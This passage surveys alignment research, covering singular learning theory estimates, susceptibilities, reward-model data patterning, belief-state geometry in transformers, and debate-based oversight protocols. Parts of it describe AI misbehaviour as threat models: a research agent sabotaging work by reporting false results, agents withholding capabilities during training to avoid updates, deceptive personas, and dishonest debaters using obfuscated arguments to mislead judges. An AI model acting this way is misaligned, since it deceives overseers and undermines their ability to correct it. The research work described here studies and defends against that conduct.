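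### Measuring the coefficient near trained weights

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Their method starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back towards their starting point, and adds random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the visited weights, multiplied by τ. This number, usually n/log n, also sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

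A single direction u, along which the loss rises by cu², shows why this works. Ignoring the pull, the sampler visits each value of u with probability proportional to e^(−τcu²), so the loss rises by 1/(2τ) on average. Multiplying by τ gives 1/2 for any positive c. A flat direction gives zero, so the sum over all directions is half the number that the data constrain.

The result is called the local learning coefficient because it describes only the neighbourhood of one trained network. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening this neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

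Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar step between layers, because mathematicians know the exact coefficients for these networks. In the group with about 1,000 weights, they tested 99 networks of two to five layers, with 10,000 sampling steps each. They tuned the sampler once per size group, and a diagnostic suggested that this might have made some of the estimates poor.

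### Stages in small transformers

Timaeus calls its approach developmental interpretability. It hopes to detect and understand the sudden changes, or phase transitions, that organise learning, and to use this knowledge to prevent dangerous capabilities and values from forming.

The first substantial test was *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues. They trained small transformers in two settings, including predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and used changes in its curve to divide training into stages. Separately, they tracked the networks' behaviour and internal computations. Most stages coincided with a significant change that the researchers could interpret.

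This agrees with the theory, but the networks were tiny, and someone who looks for an interpretable change near a given moment will often find one. When Timaeus launched, it said the strongest critique it knew of its approach was that, although phase transitions do occur in training, it was unclear how common they are and whether they make a good target for alignment. If most dangerous capabilities develop gradually, there may be no clear moment to intervene.

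### Susceptibilities

The learning coefficient is a single number, so it can show that a network has changed but not what the network has learned. Timaeus's researchers therefore developed susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the network responds to a change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the component's observable φ as the rise in overall loss when only that component's weights vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as new data replace a little of the old, divided by τ. A standard result from statistical physics turns this rate into a covariance:

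χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The sampler can estimate the covariance without any retraining.

For example, suppose the sampler visits four settings of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. The overall loss rises by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at these settings, and the loss on one closing bracket rises by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Damaging the head raises the loss on the bracket more than on the average token, so the head probably helps to predict the bracket. The covariance is 0.0125 and the susceptibility is −0.0125. A positive susceptibility would suggest that the head makes the bracket less likely.

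Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a 3-million-parameter transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and ran principal component analysis on the results. The first component explained at least 95% of the variance in each layer and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second separated five heads from the rest. Earlier experiments that removed heads one at a time had already identified these five as the induction circuit. When a token reappears in a text, this circuit predicts the token that followed it before. The separation between the induction circuit and the other heads appeared in all four networks they trained from different random starts.

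The agreement with removal experiments is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real structure. However, the second component explains only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other, and the researchers already knew which circuit to look for. The third component less clearly matched the heads known to handle brackets.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for unmapped structure in Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar values into 510 clusters. Many clusters separate different uses of the same symbol, such as a full stop inside a number and one that ends a statement. About half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. They report that tokens in the same cluster also have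 similar susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The unmatched clusters could be structure that autoencoders miss, or groups with no role in the model's computation.

### Choosing data to change a model

Susceptibilities predict how a change in data will affect a model, so researchers can also invert the calculation to find which change in data would have a desired effect. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and first demonstrated it in small transformers on synthetic tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models for chatbots tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when a shorter one is better.

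The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by testing whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the worse answer does in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers, each with a human or automated preference. They then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the loss on each split. They wanted to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, so they gave more weight to pairs that would move the losses in these directions and less to pairs that would do the opposite. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model from scratch.

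A second target specified the losses separately for each of five kinds of question, making fifteen losses in all. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
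| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, the gap between the Easy and Hard splits fell from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising good answers. The gap disappeared on ordinary chat, but on code, accuracy on both splits changed by at most half a point.

Wang and colleagues compared patterning with a simpler scheme that weights pairs only by the difference in length between the two answers. The simpler scheme overcorrected, making the model do better on Hard than on Easy, and it reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 far more than patterning did. Patterning therefore used information beyond length.

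The weights also helped explain a side effect by identifying training pairs that might have caused it. An ordinary training run gives developers no comparable list. Accuracy on Easy fell by 44 points for sensitive questions that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues found that patterning had sharply reduced the weight of 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a brief refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13 points and the gain on Hard remained.

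The same weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family. Developers could therefore calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger one in the same family, rather than repeat the estimates, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, not counting the retraining. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside the model, needs no training and gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model.

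All these gains are on the benchmark that supplied the target, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

Patterning changes the data throughout training. Researchers originally hoped to time their interventions as well, acting when a structure is about to form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) studies how a training example's influence changes from stage to stage, which is one thing they would need to know to do this. Its checks included retraining a toy model with single examples left out.

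Resolution, which Timaeus has joined, thinks the theory may show when to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for. Patterning has the same limit, because developers have to measure the unwanted behaviour before they can set a target. In the server example, they would need tests with years of logs, and anyone who had thought of those tests would already have found the problem.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

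Developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and stops at one setting, whereas the free-energy formula describes a probability distribution over all settings. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood way for singular models to learn, and lists gradient descent as a separate method. In the example of the two regions, a network might stay in A long after B has the lower free energy if no downhill path leads from A to B. Also, the n in the formula is the size of a dataset, not the number of training steps taken.

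Baker and colleagues avoid part of this objection by sampling only around a network that gradient descent has already produced. Their measurements describe the loss near that network, however training reached it, so they do not depend on gradient descent behaving like a Bayesian learner. This supports using susceptibilities and the local learning coefficient as measurements, but not the stronger claim that free energy predicts which solution training will reach, or when. The main evidence for that claim is still the rough agreement between stages in small networks. Researchers have also applied the theory to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones.

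### Whether the estimates can be trusted

The sampler may be unreliable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that it has no known convergence guarantee, and that its settings can take a lot of work to calibrate when the true coefficient is unknown. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the estimates were numerically stable only after those settings were tuned.

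Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran an outside test at the University of California, Los Angeles, described in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B completes nested brackets. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task, without using the theory. When they removed the part of these components' output that records which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61% to 15%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 60%.

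They then ran the sampler with the standard settings of Timaeus's software. It always left the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Even with the smaller step size, it moved the weights by about three times their typical size. In at least 21 of 24 conditions the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on the small batch of test data, so the loss fell below its starting value. A much stronger pull toward the starting weights kept the sampler in place, but then the loss had almost no effect on its path.

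Ji and colleagues replaced the sampler with small random changes that they checked one by one. Their estimates ranked components in almost the same order as the Fisher information, an older and simpler measure of how sharply the loss curves. The estimates also partly matched the effect of removing each component, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on ordinary text that contained brackets.

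The results on timing are more of a problem for developmental interpretability. Over 148 snapshots of training, estimates from the wandering sampler had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's growing ability to track the last open bracket. But the correlation between changes in the two from one snapshot to the next was 0.02. Using the estimate to time an intervention would require this second correlation to be high.

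This is one model on one artificial task, which it performs correctly only about 60% of the time. The sampler might also work better with longer runs on more data. Timaeus's researchers acknowledge the problem. Baker and colleagues called sampling quality their main limitation in 2025, and Wang and colleagues say they lack good theoretical control over how their samples relate to the intended posterior. Wang and colleagues also calculate that their reweighting was far too strong for the theory's small-change approximation to apply, but they defend patterning because the weights it produced did reduce the bias.

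That defence is reasonable for a method of debiasing reward models, but it supports the theory less, because the weights might work for reasons unrelated to learning coefficients. Classical influence functions also estimate how each training example affects a model, but they do not depend on singular learning theory. Reweighting the same 74,508 pairs with them would help show how much the theory contributes.

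## Simplex: belief states inside language models

Simplex, a research organisation co-founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, tries to calculate in advance what structure will form in a network, whereas singular learning theory is mainly about when structure forms. Its method comes from computational mechanics, which Filan (2024) describes in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* as a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes. Shai spent more than a decade in neuroscience before turning to AI, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, and Riechers had already published on computational mechanics. They work out what information an ideal predictor of a network's training data would have to keep track of, then look for that information inside the network.

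### What a good predictor has to remember

Suppose a server is either quiet or busy, and a monitoring program records each minute whether the server responded fast (F) or slowly (S). A quiet server responds slowly 20% of the time and a busy one 60% of the time. After each minute, the server switches state with probability 0.1. The log contains only the letters, so the state is hidden. This process is an example of a hidden Markov model.

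To predict the next letter, the reader should keep a probability for each state, starting with 0.5 for both. The first letter is S. Bayesian updating multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state produces S, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for quiet and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for busy. These rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. The server may then switch states, so the probability that it is now quiet is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

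The second letter is also S. The products are now 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which rescale to 0.125 and 0.875. After allowing for a switch, the probability of quiet is 0.20, down from 0.3. The chance that the next letter is S has risen from 40% at the start to 52%.

This pair of probabilities, 0.20 and 0.80, is the reader's belief state. It contains everything the past letters reveal about future ones, so the reader can throw the log away. In general, the update after a symbol x is

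η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The table for the letter S has rows (0.18, 0.02) for a quiet server and (0.06, 0.54) for a busy one.

A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a process that keeps repeating a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. Someone who sees 1 then 0 cannot tell which of the two was the random bit. Both observers give the next bit an even chance of being 0, but only the first knows which bit comes after it.

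### A fractal in the activations

Transformers, the networks behind language models, learn by predicting the next token. Simplex predicted that a transformer that does this well will represent belief states in its activations, the numbers it computes at each position in a text. It also predicted that the activations would have the same geometric arrangement as the beliefs. Beliefs about two hidden states lie on a line, and beliefs about three lie in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state.

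The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three letters. At each step it stays in its state or moves to another, then emits a letter that depends on the new state. Each letter an observer sees squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy. The next letter squeezes that copy again, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the letters alone, without the hidden states or beliefs. They calculated the correct belief b for every input and used linear regression to find the best map from the network's 64 activations a to that belief:

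b ≈ Wa + c

Here W is a matrix and c a fixed vector. The mapped activations closely reproduced the predicted fractal.

Since a map from 64 numbers can produce a pattern by chance, the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

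These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network stores only the probabilities of the next letter. In Mess3, those probabilities determine the belief exactly, so such a network could produce the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ, then starts again. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit.

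Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. This is better evidence than the fractal that the network tracks more than its next prediction. The map needed activations from all the layers together, which fits the theory, because before its final layer a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next bit.

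### How attention approximates the update

Each exact belief update needs the result of the previous one, but an attention head processes all earlier positions at once. It adds up one contribution per position, and in the first layer each contribution depends only on the token at that position. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the form that belief updating takes under this restriction. The network starts with the initial belief and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only one it had seen.

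In the server example, an S in the latest minute lowers the probability of quiet by 0.20. An S one minute earlier lowers it by only 0.16, because the server may have switched since. Adding these effects for two S's in a row gives 0.5 − 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.14, but the exact probability is 0.20. After four in a row, the exact probability is 0.15, but the sum is −0.09, which cannot be a probability, so a later part of the network has to correct the sum.

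Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in small transformers trained on Mess3. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections and differed from the fractal of exact beliefs. The multilayer perceptron then transformed it into the exact fractal. With each step back, the attention weight on a letter was multiplied by a constant factor of about 1 − 3x, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states.

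If x is above one third, the factor is negative, so the effect of a letter alternates in sign as the letter gets older. An attention head cannot give negative weights, so the theory implies that a single head cannot produce this alternation. Transformers with one head did perform worse on such processes, and adding a second head produced the predicted pattern. The theory does not explain how the perceptron makes its correction, and it matches the activations less well when the letters reveal much more about the hidden state.

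### Keeping beliefs separate

A joint belief about several processes can take many more numbers to describe than a separate belief about each one. For example, five separate processes, each with three hidden states, together have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while separate beliefs take two numbers each, or ten in all.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes of this size. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as having parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The researchers then added noise that linked the processes, so that representing beliefs about each process separately would lose information. The networks still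 began with about ten dimensions and expanded only later in training.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that react to each other, like two agents that take turns. Two of these researchers had also worked on the experiment with five processes. A transformer trained on the agents' joint record represented its belief about each agent in a separate part of its activations. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule implies. Edits were less precise for some other processes, and merging several symbols into one can destroy the separation.

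### Language models and ordinary text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six public language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, that had not been trained on hidden Markov models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different belief, the models' predictions generally shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief instead did not produce this shift.

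The fit is high partly because a map can easily read the last few letters from the thousands of numbers in the activations, and those letters already reveal much of the belief. Even when every letter in the prompt was independent of the others, a map could recover a surprising amount of the belief that the recent letters would imply, though for most processes the fit was better on real sequences. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models predict well. Yet their main example, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a method that uses the last three to five letters. The activations seem to contain more information than the model uses in its output.

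Simplex argues that a model might track an unfamiliar process because its training data come from many sources, so it has to infer which source it is reading as well as that source's hidden state. Suppose a network trained on flips from 29 coins with evenly spaced biases then receives flips from a fair coin. It starts by giving heads a probability of one half, which is correct. After one head, it should give more weight to the coins biased towards heads and raise the probability to about 66%. Its predictions should therefore get worse before they improve, and in Simplex's experiments they did.

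Sequences of random letters are still very unlike English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a language model to write ordinary-looking text while steering the model towards one of eight unrelated features. The features were arranged in a ring, and the active feature usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text represented the correct belief about the active feature with an R² of 0.49.

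A control transformer, trained on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the active feature, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the first transformer had learned how the feature moves. The two transformers performed equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring does not help.

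In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in ordinary text, without adding any artificial structure. With support from Simplex, Levinson searched the model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, a mixture of features predicted the next tokens better than the best single feature on at least one of two sets of examples. None of the three random control groups passed this test.

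The most promising group seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. But its mixture had an advantage only in clear cases, and a real belief should matter most in uncertain ones. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### What this could give alignment

Interpretability researchers usually find a pattern in a network, then guess what it means. If Simplex's theory worked for large models, they could derive the pattern and its meaning from the training data before looking inside the network. In ARC's vault example, the owner could read the AI's belief that the diamond was gone from a point in a geometric figure, without having to rely on a reporter network. Developers could also edit one belief without disturbing the others.

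Simplex suggests treating the personas a language model can adopt as different sources of text, so that a prompt shifts the model's belief about which persona is writing. Developers might then detect a shift towards a deceptive persona before it appears in the model's output. Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry* describes the wider aim of such research as finding structure without labels and using it to guide training.

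However, a system can have accurate beliefs and still pursue the wrong goal. Its hidden states also need not match human concepts, which is the problem natural latents address. Simplex found that when a process can be described much more compactly with quantum states, or more exotic ones, than with ordinary states, networks learn the more compact representation. It concedes that these beliefs are harder to interpret because they are not probabilities in the normal sense.

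The main objection to the programme is that its test processes are tiny and the researchers know them in advance. Jerpelea points out that a hidden Markov model generates the whole language in the original experiment, and that nobody can write down such a model for English.

Simplex has two replies. The first is that a generalised hidden Markov model can represent any probability distribution over sequences, so the theory also covers English. This is true, but researchers can't calculate which figure to look for unless they know the model. The second is that the pressure to keep beliefs separate is even stronger in frontier models, which have to track far more in limited space. This is plausible, and separate beliefs would make each figure small enough to study. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding these figures without labels will require new tools. Levinson's search method is an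 early one. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, it found all five without labels, but with a mean R² of only 0.61.

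## Debate and other oversight methods with provable guarantees

Simplex hopes to read a model's beliefs from its activations. Debate is instead meant to get the model to report its beliefs, by setting it against another AI that is rewarded for exposing its false statements. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means judging AI work that is too hard for people to check unaided.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs by having them debate each other. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and only one can win. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might answer Alaska and Bob might answer Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes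 two weeks. Each reply attacks the one before it, so the debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant.

The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. The rules require her to say how many are in the lower half of the range. If she gives the correct number, 43,390, her total implies 38,636 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob disputes that half. She then has to split that half again. Whatever numbers she gives, at least one half is wrong, and Bob can dispute it. After 20 rounds, the disputed range has shrunk to one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have found no false half to dispute.

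### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They replaced the human judge with a program whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. If one AI proposes an answer, this judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is an example.

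The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may require unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count for every range that comes up. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

Under the same assumption, the judge needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit with s logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, the gate's output and its two inputs, which is about log₂(s) + 3 bits in all. For 2²⁰ gates, that is 23 bits out of more than a million.

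### Obfuscated arguments

The limited computing power of real debaters turned out to matter in debates between people. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the opponent was allowed to question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments.

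Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 1,000 steps that together imply it. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the claim is false, so she knows there is an error, but the rules require her to point to it. If she picks at random, she wins one debate in 1,000. The judge could check the steps instead, but would have to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the error.

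Judges can't simply reject long arguments, because true ones can look the same as false ones. Even if all 1,000 steps of an argument are true, a dishonest critic can claim that one must be wrong but that he doesn't know which. Checking a step rarely distinguishes this argument from one with a single false step, where 99.9% of the steps are also true. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side.

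A debater can know that a claim is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, the unfactored number from ARC's example, is not prime. A liar who says it is prime can split the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. If the honest debater could always identify a range that does contain one, she could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They found nothing similar that she could point to in the physics arguments.

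They also describe a general way to construct these arguments. The liar picks a related statement that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for it, treats it as established, and moves on to another. After many statements, either his answer is true or he has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

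Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough to search at random or robust enough to survive a few errors. For example, if an argument fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are false, checking 30 random steps of a failed argument has about a 96% chance of finding a false one.

### Doubly efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side with realistic computing power can win, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. They treat a task as a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which require human judgement. One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which someone has to judge whether each study has a clear flaw.

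In the simplest version, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters need time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. This removes the problem in the 1,000-step example, because each step is simple enough for Bob to check them all and find the false one.

People often disagree, so in another version Alice states how likely a person is to say yes to each question. Suppose she says that 75% of people would see a flaw in a study, and Bob objects. Human raters then look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

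Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore depends on a constant K such that changing each answer's probability by no more than δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. For instructions that return yes only if 1,000 separate judgements are all yes, K is about 1,000. If each yes becomes 99.9% likely instead of certain, the chance of a final yes falls from 100% to 37%. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

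The number of judgements is constant, but it can be large. With K = 1, the protocol as stated in the paper requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify a version with different constants.

The requirement to write out the whole argument is a more basic limitation. An AI may solve a problem in a few steps using its own concepts, while a version that people can judge is far longer. If the length of the human-readable version were the cube of the original's, a 10,000-step solution would become a trillion steps long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the AI may be unable to produce such a version. The debaters could instead break the argument into subproblems and explore only part of it, but natural ways of doing so bring obfuscated arguments back.

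Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether debate works when the judge is wrong about some questions, or when the debaters predict human judgement imperfectly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols that use a single AI for similar tasks.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into parts, but the critic no longer has to find the error. Each round has four moves:

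1. Alice, the prover, says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. Her gain or loss is proportional to the size of the conflict. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

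Suppose Alice reaches the 1,000 steps by splitting a false claim into ten parts, each part into ten more, and each of those into ten again. Bob says the claim is false and one of the ten parts must be wrong. He doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. He then gives 99% to each part of whichever one Alice picks, and 99.9% to each part in the next round. The final step is almost certainly true, so his estimate is off by only 0.001. Alice gains almost nothing, whereas in the earlier game she would have won 999 debates out of 1,000.

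Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward close to a limit, which falls as she gives more wrong answers. Bob may need to consult Alice's strategy many times, but the computation he needs is within a fixed bound relative to hers.

A dishonest Bob can also use the same estimates. If all 1,000 steps are true, he can still call the claim false and answer 90%, 99% and 99.9%, and an honest Alice can again catch only an error of 0.001. The theorem guarantees that she wins only if the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

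For example, suppose six of nine studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to reverse it. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of errors among the six is at most 6ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 3ε. The argument is therefore 3-stable. If the conclusion required all nine studies to be right, a single error would be enough to overturn it, and ρ would be 9.

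If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument with d levels, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Developers need to run roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. With three levels of nine subclaims, that is about 27 debates if ρ is 3, compared with about 729 if Bob had to search at random. If every subclaim has to be true, as in the 1,000-step argument, ρ equals the number of subclaims and the method has no such advantage.

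Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine these results into a theorem about equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. At every such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, or 95% when ε = 1%. The theorem's conditions are strict. In the example with ρ = 3 and three levels, the debaters would need to know the answer and have a stable argument for all but about 0.012% of questions.

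If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safe choice, because the protocol can't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. Mathematical proofs may often be unstable, since one false step can invalidate a proof, so they suggest checking proofs by machine and using debate for vaguer claims.

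Bob may also need too much computation. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For nine subclaims, this factor is about 134 million. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that anyone could train him, because it constructs him by a procedure that would need the correct answers at every step.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error that came from the preprint's definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected it. Irving, one of the original researchers, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

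### From a theorem to a trained model

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants to use such theorems in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. UK AISI says the team relies on asymptotic guarantees alongside other evidence. The team starts with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. Irving has since continued this programme at Resolution.

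*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument for the safety of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent to be honest through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. Even with this training, a theorem about debate applies to the agent only if several other conditions hold.

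The debate protocol itself has to reward honesty when the debaters have limited computing power. When UK AISI published its agenda, it expected obfuscated arguments to prevent debate from converging to honesty. Prover-estimator debate reduces this problem only for stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

The human judgements used in training also have to be good enough. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might accept whatever they already believed, however good the counterargument. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving compares a flawed judge to a weak opponent at Go. A model that trains against the same weak opponent for long enough learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to strong players.

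In a discussion of UK AISI's agenda, one of its researchers suggests assuming that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would check whether errors in that fraction could reverse the answer and, if so, report uncertainty. In the nine-study example, it would accept the majority's conclusion if at most one judgement could be wrong, but not if two could be. The designers would still have to choose the fraction.

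Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. If the model gives an honest answer to some type of question once in a million attempts, a training run with 100,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of ever rewarding one. The model might also deliberately avoid certain behaviour. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that withhold capabilities during training to avoid unwanted updates. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the model explored enough, and more training doesn't provide that evidence if the model controls what it tries.

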